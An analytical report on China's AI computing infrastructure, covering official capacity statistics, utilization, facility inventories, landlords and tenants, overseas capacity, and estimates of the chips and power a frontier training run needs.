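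Some companies try to pool scattered machines. China Telecom's scheduling platform, Xirang, had connected more than 77 exaflops by mid-2026, according to CAICT's *云计算产业发展研究报告(2026年)* (2026). Fang Lei, who sells AI computing, told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that fast dedicated networks now let a model developer buy capacity from two suppliers in different places and use both. This is easy with separate jobs, such as training at one site and serving customers from the other. Running a single training job across both sites is much harder, and Fang's remark does not show that anyone has done it.

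The national platform is a better guide to what the state could direct. According to Gao and CCPIT, it could send work to 96,000 petaflops in December 2025 and 110,000 by the June 2026 report, the latter being about 7 percent of the country's intelligent computing. This is not an upper limit, because a government running a crash program could requisition chips without going through the platform. For now, the state uses the platform, its official tool for directing computing, for ordinary economic projects, research and public services.

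The 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips each are more relevant to frontier training. Together they contain at least 420,000 chips, though these may be slower than H100s. The official count omits the clusters' names and sizes, so a given cluster could have 10,000 chips or 100,000. It also does not show whether the owner uses all the chips for one job or divides them among hundreds of customers.

### General-purpose or intelligent

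Accounts of what the western hubs contain seem to contradict each other. In *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, an article critical of the program, Irene and Nick write that Communications Weekly, a newspaper under MIIT, found in March 2026 that some western hubs still consisted mainly of general-purpose computing. In June 2026, Lian put Hohhot's total capacity at 125,000 petaflops, 96 percent of it intelligent computing.

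The two reports may describe different places, but both could also be true of the same place, because a percentage of petaflops is very different from a percentage of racks. By Lian's figures, Hohhot would have about 120,000 petaflops on AI chips and 5,000 on ordinary processors. In 16-bit terms, the AI capacity equals about 121,000 H100s. By the Beijing government's glossary, one exaflop equals about 500,000 common server processors, so the other 5,000 petaflops would equal about 2.5 million processors.

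If each processor draws 200 watts and each H100 draws 1,300 watts including its share of the server, the processors need about 500 megawatts and the accelerators about 160. The 4 percent of Hohhot's computing that is general-purpose would then use about three times as much power as the other 96 percent. Newer processors are faster than the glossary assumes, so fewer would be needed, and Chinese accelerators generally need more power than Nvidia's for the same work. Both would narrow the gap, but a city whose computing is 96 percent "intelligent" can still have ordinary servers in most of its racks.

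The share of capacity counted as intelligent computing also depends on the precision used to rate the chips. In a site with 1,000 H100s and 50,000 ordinary processors of the kind in the glossary, the processors supply 0.1 exaflops. If the owner rates the H100s at 16-bit precision, they add 0.99 exaflops, and intelligent computing makes up 91 percent of the site's capacity. At 32-bit precision, they add 0.067 exaflops, and the share falls to 40 percent.

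So ranking regions by this percentage would be unwise. According to the Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026), the eastern province had 88.29 exaflops of computing power at the end of 2025, of which 65.51, or 74 percent, was intelligent computing. Hohhot's share may be higher because it has built more AI halls in recent years or because its officials counted differently.

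A high share does show that a place has many accelerators. Lian names Volcano Engine and the computing company Paratera among the operators of ten-thousand-chip clusters in Hohhot, and also mentions clusters of Huawei and Enflame chips. These details are more useful than the percentage because they identify particular machines. A hub with a low share may still contain one very large accelerator cluster among hundreds of halls of ordinary servers.

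Specialists disagree on how AI computing divides between training and inference. CAICT's April 2026 study of AI computing services puts training at more than 70 percent of current demand, but a footnote to the same passage cites an IDC forecast that training would fall to 27.4 percent of Chinese intelligent computing by 2025. The two numbers may measure different things, but an analyst can't rely on either as a base rate for the share of AI halls that are training models.

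Hohhot's target for the end of 2026 is at least 400,000 petaflops, more than three times its current total. Lian says the city will strive to reach it. The gap of 275,000 petaflops is equivalent to about 278,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. New halls built to close that gap would be part of an announced local plan, even if one or two later turned out to house a frontier laboratory.

### Empty racks, idle chips and unsuitable chips

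Reports of "low utilization" mix up several conditions, partly because the Chinese term 利用率 is used in more than one way. In the Beijing glossary, data-center utilization is the number of racks in use divided by the total, which is the same as rack occupancy. Elsewhere, the term refers to how busy the chips are. An English article that reports "utilization below 50 percent" may be describing unused racks or underused chips.

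Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, described an intelligent computing center that a western city had built more than 20 kilometers out of town for the cool weather, cheap land and clean energy. Irene and Nick's summary of the report gives separate figures for rack occupancy and server utilization: the center had filled less than half of its racks, and the servers it had installed were less than 30 percent utilized. Multiplied together, these figures mean the center was doing less than 15 percent of the work it could have done with every rack full and busy. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

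Empty racks and idle accelerators have different causes and costs. An owner can leave a rack's space and power unused fairly cheaply, but an idle accelerator is an expensive machine losing value. Irene and Nick cite an estimate by their colleague Aqib Zakaria that electricity makes up only about 5 percent of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt AI facility, while most of the money goes into construction and chips. An operator with chips that customers want therefore has a strong reason to keep them busy. When accelerators stay idle for months, customers probably find something wrong with the chips, network, service or price.

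National figures for chip use are scarce. Secondary accounts say CAICT found that utilization of intelligent computing was 36.8 percent in 2025. No CAICT publication has surfaced with this number, so its definition is unknown. It could be the share of chips that customers had rented, the share of hours the chips were working, or the share of peak speed they delivered.

The definition matters because even a busy training cluster may score below 40 percent on the last of these measures. Chips in a large training job spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. In its July 2026 study of cloud computing, CAICT claims that better scheduling can raise utilization in thousand-chip training jobs from under 40 percent to more than 60 percent. Those chips are already assigned to a customer's job, so nobody else can use their idle capacity. A national average of 36.8 percent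 might therefore reflect thousands of abandoned machines, fully rented machines running inefficient software, or some of each.

Unsuitable chips are a separate problem. Chips may work and be available to rent, but the customer's software does not run on them, there are too few in one place, or the network between them is too slow. Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) adds that some operators lacked the skills for complex AI work. CAICT's 2025 study found that use varied widely between AI centers and singled out those built by local governments and state-owned investors. This fits the program's incentives, since a local government gets credit for opening a center before anyone knows whether customers will come.

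### Speculative building

The idle centers are partly a result of policy. The program was meant partly to fill existing western data centers, but Qingyang, which had little existing capacity, planned 150,000 new standard racks (375 megawatts) by the end of 2023. Yet the seven projects under way there in mid-2022 had a combined budget of under 2 billion yuan.

A second wave followed the boom in language models. In September 2024, Data Center Knowledge reported a plan for 50 intelligent computing centers by 2025 and one estimate that companies were already building 70. By the end of that year, Science and Technology Daily counted nearly 150 projects in operation and nearly 400 more that developers were building or planning, and it criticized systems that did not match real needs. Such counts depend heavily on what qualifies as a center. Most of the projects were probably small, since there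 were 42 clusters of ten thousand chips at the end of 2025.

China Economic Weekly, another state publication that Irene and Nick cite, found local governments from Ningxia to Guizhou building AI computing parks much as they had once built real estate, hoping tenants would appear. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, a commentary in Australia's The Strategist, blames competition between governments for speculative and fragmented construction under the program.

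The criticism is credible, especially because much of it comes from state newspapers and government institutes, which have little reason to exaggerate failure. Even Lian, in an otherwise promotional article on Hohhot, concedes that the city still has to improve its utilization. But critics naturally choose the worst cases, and nobody has published a list of idle centers with their sizes. If most are as small as the one in Taizhou, a hundred idle centers would account for only about 40,000 petaflops, or 2.5 percent of the national total.

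### Does idle capacity rule out a frontier effort?

Tencent's experience shows how a shortage and a surplus of computing capacity can exist together. The company planned to spend heavily on computing in 2025, but its capital expenditure grew by only 3 percent, to 79.2 billion yuan, and missed its target. Its president, Martin Lau, explained that the company had long been unable to get the AI chips it wanted, China Securities Journal reported. Tencent spent 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 alone, and the head of its cloud business said it was still short of capacity. In the month of that statement, Dagong said that temporary shortages and long-term idleness existed side by side across the industry.

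Old data centers can't relieve such a shortage. Many are retail-style buildings that rent single cabinets to many small customers, and their vacancy reflects demand for website hosting and backups. A cabinet with a 2.5-kilowatt supply cannot power a server with eight H100s, which draws about 10 kilowatts. The owner would have to replace the electrical supply and the cooling, and might also have to strengthen the floor. Without those changes, a building with 10,000 such cabinets, half of them empty, nominally has 12.5 megawatts to spare but cannot run even one of these servers.

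National averages can also conceal a large effort. If the country had 1.6 million H100-equivalents that were 36.8 percent busy on average, and one laboratory ran 100,000 of them continuously, the rest would be 32.6 percent busy. An observer who had only the national average could not tell whether that laboratory existed.

A shortage is equally poor evidence that someone is training a frontier model. CAICT cites official figures showing that Chinese users' daily token consumption rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, a 1,400-fold increase. Answering requests on that scale takes many accelerators, and a cloud company could run out of them without training anything new.

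Idle capacity is some evidence against a crash program if the idle chips are suitable for advanced AI. A government that had put advanced AI above commercial priorities would probably find work for a large, well-connected accelerator cluster, especially one it owned, while companies such as Tencent were short of chips. If such a cluster stayed idle for months, the most likely explanation would be that nobody was directing national computing toward a single goal. The published cases are weaker evidence because they involve small local centers, half-empty buildings and chips with software that is hard to use, all of which even a determined planner might leave idle.

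## Facility inventories: where the capacity is and who holds it

National totals don't show where the capacity is, so analysts outside the government compile inventories that list each data center's location, owner, size and construction status. A good inventory can establish whether a site exists and who owns it, but it provides much weaker evidence of what the machines inside are doing.

### How analysts build an inventory

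Most people who compile these inventories start with documents. Publicly listed data-center landlords report how much capacity they have in service and under contract. Permits, such as the approval for the Datong substation, give a site's location and power capacity. Local governments announce signings, and companies announce leases. Compilers then check satellite images to see whether anything has been built. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, describes a public database that the institute's staff compile from images, permits and other open sources.

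The compiler then has to work out which records describe the same building. A campus may appear under its landlord's name in a filing, its tenant's in a lease and a local project name in a permit. Companies also change names. Hanso's list of investors uses the landlord VNET's former name, 21Vianet. Anyone who took these for two companies would count some buildings twice.

Size and opening date usually have to be estimated. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), an entry on one campus in Inner Mongolia, works out power from the cooling equipment and assumes that each building began operating three months after its structure was complete, which gives 221 megawatts of IT power. The buildings are near certain and the power figure is a careful estimate, but the entry marks its naming of ByteDance as the user "speculative".

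Announcements are the easiest data to collect and the least reliable. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* draws on a 2024 dataset that the researcher Andrew Stokols compiled from news reports and company announcements. The announced projects in the hubs totaled about 300 billion yuan, almost 75 percent of the planned 400 billion. Hanso cites an official figure of 43.5 billion yuan for direct investment in the hubs by June 2024. The two figures may be based on different definitions of investment, but much of the sevenfold gap is probably money that companies had announced but not yet spent.

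### The main inventories

The widest count comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) reported in September that the firm had tracked more than 1,000 facilities belonging to over 60 companies and totaling more than 24 gigawatts. They put the United States at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa together at about 14. The Chinese figure excludes about 20 gigawatts of projects with delivery dates and another 30 gigawatts that companies have only announced. The firm's global model measures IT power, according to SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*. The firm says it built the Chinese version to the same standard, and that version also shows subscribers the tenant of each building.

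BloombergNEF published its own study the same month. The Star reports its main findings, which concern regions more than individual sites. Live IT capacity, meaning equipment in active use, is on course to more than double in five years. The north and northwest have more than half the projects in the pipeline but, in BloombergNEF's words, "a much smaller operating fleet".

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American policy organization SCSP, covers only AI data centers. It identifies 207 Chinese-owned sites that Chinese sources called intelligent computing centers or supercomputing centers. Of these, 106 were in operation and 101 had only been announced. The combined capacity of all 207 is more than 750 exaflops.

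That total needs several corrections. For phased projects, the compilers used the maximum planned capacity, and they classed a site as operational if any part of it was running, so even the 350 exaflops at "operational" sites include unbuilt halls. They usually couldn't establish the numerical precision of the figures. They also count 184 sites with known capacity in one place and 170 in another, while their breakdown by status adds up to 168. Assuming 168 sites and 16-bit precision, the average site has the capacity of about 4,500 H100s, less than half the size of a ten-thousand-chip cluster.

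The list also seems to miss a lot. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives an official count of 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision for June 2025, the month of the Strider report. So the official count of existing capacity was already larger than a total that included plans for years ahead. The search terms are a likely reason. If ByteDance fills a rented building with accelerators and nobody describes it as an "intelligent computing center", the building never enters the list. (Tao's figure also bears on the unexplained doubling of the official total in late 2025. If the mid-2025 count was already at 16-bit precision, a change of precision can't be the cause.)

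Epoch AI covers far fewer sites in more detail. Besides the VNET campus, its Chinese entries include *Huawei Horinger* (2026), at 170 megawatts, and *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026), at 169. The three sites add up to 560 megawatts, a little over 2 percent of the SemiAnalysis total.

| Inventory | What the compilers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everlyn and colleagues, September 2026 | Data centers of all kinds in China | Over 1,000 facilities and 24 GW, plus about 20 GW with dates and 30 GW announced |
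| BloombergNEF in The Star, September 2026 | Live capacity and pipeline by region | Over half the pipeline in the north and northwest |
| Strider and SCSP, June 2025 | Sites that Chinese sources call AI or supercomputing centers | 207 centers, over 750 exaflops including plans |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Large AI data centers worldwide | 99 sites, 15.7 GW, including the three Chinese sites above |

### Why published estimates differ fifteenfold

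Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of Chinese data-center capacity differ by a factor of 15. They do not list the estimates, so readers can't trace the gap to particular mistakes. But ordinary choices about what to count can produce a gap that wide, even if no one is wrong about the buildings.

Two analysts can use the same inventory and report totals that differ by a factor of 17. Suppose the first adds all the dated and announced projects to the 24 gigawatts in the SemiAnalysis count, which gives 74 gigawatts, and reports power at the grid connection instead of at the servers. Epoch AI puts the overhead for cooling and other equipment at 20 to 50 percent, and at 30 percent her total becomes 96 gigawatts. The second counts only the operating sites of the state carriers, which own about a third of the 24 gigawatts, and reports average consumption, which Epoch AI says is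 typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. At 70 percent, his total is 5.6 gigawatts.

The official 13.73 million standard racks have a nominal capacity of about 34 gigawatts, 10 gigawatts more than SemiAnalysis found. The government probably counts many server rooms that SemiAnalysis doesn't list, belonging to smaller operators, banks and public bodies. Analysts can also misjudge capacity by mistaking physical cabinets for standard racks. At the Zhangbei site that serves Alibaba, this mistake would understate the power nearly fivefold.

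Estimates based on electricity use also vary. BloombergNEF expects data centers to use 329 terawatt-hours in 2030, an increase of 151 percent, which implies a baseline of about 131 terawatt-hours. The other estimate in circulation is about 170 terawatt-hours for 2025. The rating agency Dagong's scenario for 2030 is more than 700 terawatt-hours, over twice BloombergNEF's forecast.

Someone assessing a particular site can misjudge its share of capacity by using the wrong total. A one-gigawatt campus equals about 4 percent of the 24 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis counts as delivered, but just over 1 percent of the 74-gigawatt total that includes every announcement.

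### What companies have built in each hub

No public inventory gives the power capacity of every hub. The closest substitute is Hanso's compilation of computing capacity at the end of 2024. Hanso and Sinocities are the sources for the operators in the table, and some of those operators had only announced their sites.

| Hub | Exaflops, end of 2024 | Main operators | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
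| Guizhou | 55, precision not stated | Huawei, Tencent, Apple, carriers | Cloud services, storage |
| Inner Mongolia | 50.6, precision not stated | Carriers and state banks near Hohhot; Apple, Huawei and Kuaishou in Ulanqab | Backup, cloud services, increasingly AI |
| Gansu (Qingyang) | 50, precision not stated | Kingsoft Cloud, carriers | Storage; little detail on the rest |
| Ningxia | 31 at 16-bit | Carriers, Amazon's cloud business, Tencent, Baidu | Rack rental, storage |
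| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei (Zhangjiakou) | 22.8 at 32-bit | Alibaba, Tencent, Chindata, GDS, carriers | Cloud services for the Beijing area |
| Yangtze River Delta | No total | Huawei, ByteDance and carriers in Wuhu | Games, film and model serving in Wuhu |
| Greater Bay Area (Shaoguan) | 50.6, precision not stated | China Unicom and technology companies | Overflow from Guangzhou and Shenzhen |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Sichuan 15, Chongqing 3, precision not stated | China Mobile, China Telecom | Little detail |

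These figures can't be used to rank these places. Ningxia's total is 31 and Zhangjiakou's is 22.8, but Zhangjiakou's would very likely be the larger if both were stated at the same precision. Shaoguan and Inner Mongolia have exactly the same total, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Chongqing's 3 exaflops at the end of 2024 is hard to reconcile with the 30 that the city later claimed for 2025.

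Guizhou began recruiting data centers in 2013. The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* describes Huawei's largest data center there, a complex that resembles a European town. Tencent has a large campus in the same district, and Apple opened its first Chinese data center there to store Chinese users' data, as a 2017 law required. Hanso also lists the game company NetEase, the appliance maker Midea and several banks as investors in the hub. This is mostly the cloud and storage business that the planners wanted. The province now has dozens of data centers, but no public total of their capacity in megawatts has surfaced.

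The two halves of the Horinger zone in Inner Mongolia have attracted different owners. Sinocities found that state carriers and national banks dominated the Hohhot side, where China Telecom began work in 2011, while Ulanqab had drawn more private investment. The balance has since shifted toward Ulanqab. Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026), a Xinhua article, reports that the whole region had 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, nearly four times its level less than two years earlier. Hohhot had 125,000 petaflops in June. If officials counted both the same way, about 238,000 petaflops were outside Hohhot, probably mostly in Ulanqab. At 16-bit precision, that would equal about 240,000 H100s.

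Zhangjiakou has two groups of sites. One is in Zhangbei, on the northern grassland, where Alibaba opened its facility in 2016 and the data-center landlord GDS followed. The other is in Huailai county, close to Beijing's border, and includes Tencent, the landlord Chindata and newer projects by the telecom carriers. Zhangjiakou is close enough to Beijing to serve customers there, so some of this building would probably have happened without the program.

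Gansu and Ningxia are harder to describe because the sources conflict. Hanso gives Qingyang, in Gansu, 50 exaflops at the end of 2024, about as much as Inner Mongolia, while Sinocities called it one of the smaller zones in the same year. For Ningxia, Hanso lists technology companies as investors and no carriers. Sinocities found that the three carriers owned most of the announced data centers in Zhongwei, the hub's data-center zone. Both lists are probably incomplete. A manager at a local data company said that Zhongwei mainly rented out racks. Critics call the general pattern "Eastern Data, Western Storage".

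Zhongwei has a much larger target of 800 exaflops at 16-bit precision by 2027, about half of the official national total at the end of 2025. Hanso found local documents that support the target but judged it unfeasible. An inventory that included the target would give Ningxia a huge share of Chinese AI computing based on a plan.

Network costs partly explain why western sites ended up with storage. Hanso reports that data leaving Qingyang travel west to Lanzhou, then southeast to Xi'an, before they reach the east. A private line of one gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan a month and can account for 75 percent of the cost of some computing tasks. That is a serious obstacle for work that constantly sends data back and forth, but it would hardly affect training. Sending 50 terabytes of training text over such a line takes less than five days, and the computing afterward may last for months.

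Several large sites lie outside the eight official hubs, so a search limited to the hubs would miss them. Chindata, which earns most of its revenue from ByteDance, has built heavily around Datong in Shanxi, between Zhangjiakou and Hohhot. In Xinjiang, Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes a 24,000-petaflop center that Chongqing and other cities can use. The article equates this capacity with 12,000 H100s, but at 16-bit precision it would take about 24,000.

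### Has computing moved west?

Irene and Nick call the program "fake" because they think most new capacity has gone to cheap land near rich eastern cities. Their main evidence is a ranking of provinces that they credit to 2025 CAICT data: Hebei, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong, in that order. They add that only four of the eight hubs are remote and that skilled staff are scarce outside the main economic regions. Tao likewise finds that the most advanced AI centers are in the largest and richest cities, and that many western sites still do storage and general-purpose computing.

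BloombergNEF's results seem to show the opposite. The north and northwest have more than half of the pipeline and should pass Beijing, Shanghai and the other established centers by 2028 to become the country's largest source of computing capacity.

Separating existing buildings from planned ones resolves most of the disagreement. BloombergNEF forecasts that national live capacity will more than double, and that the north and northwest could have a third of it by 2030. If capacity exactly doubles and half of the additions go to the region, it must have about a sixth of today's capacity to reach a third. Faster national growth or a larger share of the additions would make that starting share smaller. So if the region gets at least half of the additions, the forecast implies that at least five-sixths of today's live capacity is elsewhere, which fits the ranking that Irene and Nick use.

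The rest of the disagreement is over what "west" means. Official texts count Ulanqab as western because it is in one of the four inland hubs. But it is only about 350 kilometers from Beijing, less than two hours by high-speed train, and the Xinhua article gives a network delay of under 5 milliseconds between them. Zhangbei, which Irene and Nick would count as Beijing's hinterland, is on the same cold grassland. A line between "near Beijing" and "the west" has to pass between these two places, and moving it slightly would reclassify several gigawatts of capacity.

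Inner Mongolia probably accounts for much of the movement that BloombergNEF found. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026), in *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, report 25 gigawatts of announced projects there alone. Everlyn and colleagues count about 50 gigawatts of dated and announced projects nationwide. The comparison is rough, because the regional figure is two months newer and may include halls already in operation. Still, it suggests that developers are mainly choosing sites north and northwest of Beijing, in a region that can serve the capital in real time. There is much less evidence of a comparable rush to Gansu or Ningxia.

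Inner Mongolia has far more AI computing than its own residents need. The region has about 24 million people, less than 2 percent of China's population, but its 363,000 petaflops in August 2026 equaled 23 percent of the national total from eight months earlier. Its true share is lower because the national total has grown since then. Irene and Nick therefore go too far when they suggest that the western data centers exist to serve the inference needs of a sparse local population.

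The program may not have caused the movement. A reader who replied to the article on ChinaTalk argued that "the west" in Chinese economic policy often means less-developed regions, so data centers outside the crowded coastal cities count as success. That reading is fair, because four of the hubs are in developed regions and the 60 percent target for new computing covers all eight. But by that standard, the program would be very unlikely to fail. Alibaba was in Zhangbei six years before the launch, and companies short of land and power around Beijing would have had reason to build farther north without the program.

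For an analyst assessing a new site, its location matters more than this argument about credit. As of late 2026, another very large campus was most likely to appear in Inner Mongolia. Tan and colleagues cite a local report of 22 data-center projects and nearly 30,000 construction workers in one Ulanqab development zone. A very large campus in Qingyang or Zhongwei would be more unusual, though local governments there are eager for one.

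### Landlords and tenants

Inventories can record both the company that owns a building and the company that occupies it, which in China are often different. State carriers held most of the market in the 2010s and still own about a third of national capacity (some 8 gigawatts), according to Everlyn and colleagues. ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth of the capacity that builders have delivered and rents nearly all of it. The two shares can overlap, since a carrier may own a hall that ByteDance occupies.

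Figures from the same firm, relayed in 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*, show how the largest technology companies should stand at the end of 2026.

| Company | Gigawatts in China | Rented or self-built |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 5.3 | Almost all rented |
| Alibaba | 3.9 | More rented than self-built |
| Tencent | 2.4 | Similar amounts of each |
| Baidu | 1.1 | More rented than self-built |
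| Huawei | 1.0 | Almost all self-built |

These five would hold 13.7 of the 24 gigawatts, or about 57 percent. Some of that capacity may still lack machines. The same article cites a July 2026 Goldman Sachs study, which found that customers were moving into new halls more slowly than expected, partly because both Chinese and imported chips were scarce.

Because so much of the capacity is rented, an inventory based on American stock-exchange filings would miss most of the growth at the two largest tenants, ByteDance and Alibaba. GDS and VNET, the only two Chinese data-center landlords listed in the United States, signed 1.3 gigawatts of wholesale orders in the first half of 2026, but they won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and September 2026. The rest went to landlords that publish less, and ByteDance itself is private.

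A data center's landlord may be an industrial company rather than a technology company. Tan and colleagues visited Galaxy, a campus in Ulanqab that will have up to 800 megawatts of IT power. Its owner is Envision, which makes wind turbines and has a blade factory across the road. Envision delivered the first 120 megawatts in August 2026, within a year of starting, and is building all four phases to the specifications of two internet companies that Tan and colleagues do not name. Returns on the buildings are low, but each data center also creates demand for Envision's power equipment. Other industrial groups with experience in energy or construction are also entering the business.

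Galaxy is a commercial landlord in Ulanqab with two large customers, but in a permit database it would appear as a wind-turbine manufacturer building an enormous windowless complex beside a dedicated power line. That might look like a front for something secret. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that an unremarkable name such as China Mobile rules out an important AI tenant. A landlord's name does not indicate what the halls contain, because it is about equally likely to appear whether they hold bank records, a video service or a model in training.

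The form of the lease is somewhat more useful. If one customer takes a whole building and specifies its design in advance, the site is probably not a retail data center, which rules out some of the ordinary explanations. But the customer could still be a company like ByteDance, which needs space for video, advertising, cloud services and chatbots as well as for training. A 100-megawatt training hall would be less than 2 percent of ByteDance's 5.3 gigawatts.

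Even a data center that a company built itself can serve outside customers. Huawei owns nearly all of its capacity, but it sells cloud services, so its name on the building and the chips doesn't show who is using them.

A military link in an owner's records adds little to the case for a crash program, because such links are common in ordinary data centers. Strider and SCSP examined 856 owners, operators, technology suppliers and parent companies of AI data centers and found that 88 had links to the military, the defense industry or organizations under American restrictions. These links include being a registered supplier to the armed forces, as many large Chinese firms are. Military units also rent space at China Mobile's Hohhot campus.

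### Capacity rented abroad

The 24 gigawatts exclude the computing capacity that Chinese companies use abroad. Everlyn and colleagues expect the large Chinese cloud and internet companies to double their leased data-center capacity overseas between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. That implies about 2 gigawatts in 2026, or roughly 15 percent of what the five companies in the table are expected to hold in China.

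The true amount is larger, because the estimate covers leased data-center space but not the hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 200,000 H100s would add about 260 megawatts. A Western company owns these rented chips and perhaps the building too, so a Chinese name may not appear anywhere at the site.

Inventories treat sites outside China inconsistently. Strider and SCSP included two among their 207 sites, one in Jakarta and one in Pasig, in the Philippines, because Chinese organizations own them. Their method would exclude a Malaysian data hall that a Chinese company fills with servers but a foreign landlord owns. Epoch AI lists large campuses in the Malaysian state of Johor under their landlord, DayOne.

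Computing capacity abroad weakens any conclusion based on searching the hubs alone. Advanced Nvidia chips are easier to obtain in many other countries than in China, so a Chinese laboratory has a commercial reason to train a frontier model abroad, and finding nothing in Inner Mongolia would not rule that out. A crash program is less likely to depend on foreign sites, because host governments could inspect them or cut them off. However, the Chinese government encourages building abroad as ordinary policy. MIIT's 2023 plan for computing infrastructure, which Strider and SCSP discuss, calls for computing facilities in countries that take part in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program.

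## Engineering calculation: how large a frontier training site must be

An analyst can use a short calculation to roughly estimate how much power a frontier training run needs, then compare the result with the power figures in an inventory. The comparison can rule out a small site for the very largest runs, but it can't identify a frontier site, because some strong models were trained on small clusters and ordinary AI services can fill enormous ones.

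### From operations to megawatts

The number of chips depends on how much arithmetic the run involves, how long it may take, how fast each chip is and how much of that speed the operator achieves:

> Chips needed = training operations ÷ (run time in seconds × peak speed of one chip × share of peak achieved)

Training operations are the multiplications and additions in the final run. Engineers usually estimate their number as six times the model's active parameters times its training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and the active ones are those used for a given token, which in many recent models are only a small part of the total. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per active parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The estimate leaves out some of the work, so *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware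 Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) treats it as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If each chip averages 40 percent of that peak speed over a 100-day run, or 8.64 million seconds, it completes about 3.46 × 10²¹ operations, and a run of Grok 4's size needs about 145,000 chips.

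An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and networking equipment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 1,275 watts for the server alone and 1,453 watts with other computing equipment. The site therefore needs about 200 megawatts of IT power, or 81,000 standard racks. At a PUE of 1.2, it would draw about 240 megawatts from the grid. VNET's campus in Ulanqab, with an estimated 221 megawatts of IT power, would be just large enough. The 100-megawatt first phase of the Volcano Engine complex would need about 200 days for the same run.

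### Larger runs and other chips

The largest American laboratories don't publish how many operations they used to train their 2026 models, so estimates are largely guesswork. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nesov (2026) estimates that the largest 2026 models took 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations to train. He assumes 200,000 H100s and 300 megawatts for three months. He uses the same formula, but with the H100's 8-bit speed, about twice its 16-bit speed. At 16-bit precision and over 100 days, his run would need about 376,000 chips. Nesov started from the power he thought a company could spare for one run, so his figure is not independent evidence of how much power the models used.

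Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 chips and probably more. The formula gives a similar answer, with 145,000 H100s at 8-bit precision and 289,000 at 16-bit.

A run ten times the size of Grok 4's is a reasonable upper case for late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it increases tenfold in 17 months, and December 2026 is 17 months after Grok 4's release. A run of that size lasting 100 days would need 1.45 million H100s and about 2 gigawatts of power. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data center, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, so the run would occupy nearly all of it.

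The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. The second, third and fourth rows each differ from the first row only in the stated assumption.

| Assumptions | Chips for 5 × 10²⁶ operations | IT power | IT power for a run ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 100 days, 40% of peak | 145,000 | 200 MW | 2 GW |
| 25% of peak | 231,000 | 320 MW | 3.2 GW |
| 200 days | 72,000 | 100 MW | 1 GW |
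| 8-bit arithmetic | 72,000 | 100 MW | 1 GW |
| Nvidia GB200, 16-bit, 100 days, 40% of peak | 57,000 | 120 MW | 1.2 GW |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, 100 days | 510,000 | 730 MW | 7.3 GW |

The GB200 row uses Epoch AI's figures for this newer Nvidia chip, which is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and needs about 2.1 kilowatts. The Ascend row scales up Cunningham's estimate that 50,000 of these chips would need about 49 days for a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. His range of 33 to 146 days would mean a requirement of about 340,000 to 1.5 million Ascend chips. The power figure assumes that each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, as much as Huawei's older 910C.

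A laboratory that trained only on domestic chips would therefore need a much larger site for the same training run. The larger site would be easier to find, though it might look like a very large commercial campus.

### What a training hall needs

A hall for storage or websites can run on a few kilowatts per cabinet. Even Alibaba's Zhangbei site averages only about 12 kilowatts. Based on Epoch AI's figure for server power, a rack of 72 GB200 chips draws about 132 kilowatts, the same as 53 standard racks.

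All of that power turns into heat in a space the size of a large wardrobe. If air warms by 15 °C as it passes through a cabinet, each cubic meter carries away about 18 kilojoules. A 2.5-kilowatt cabinet needs about 0.14 cubic meters of air per second, which ordinary fans can supply. The GB200 rack would need more than 7 cubic meters per second, so its designers use liquid cooling. An operator can still cool H100 servers with air by spacing them out and installing enough fans and chillers.

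Training also needs its fast network because a large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory and has to be split across many chips. *Agora* (2026), a paper on decentralized training, describes how these chips work in lockstep and exchange results at each step.

| | Storage and web hosting | AI inference | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per cabinet | Usually a few kilowatts, sometimes over 10 | From about 10 to over 100 kilowatts | From about 10 to over 100 kilowatts |
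| Cooling | Fans, often with outside air | Heavy air cooling or liquid | Heavy air cooling or liquid |
| Chips on one job | One or a few | One to several hundred | Tens of thousands or more |
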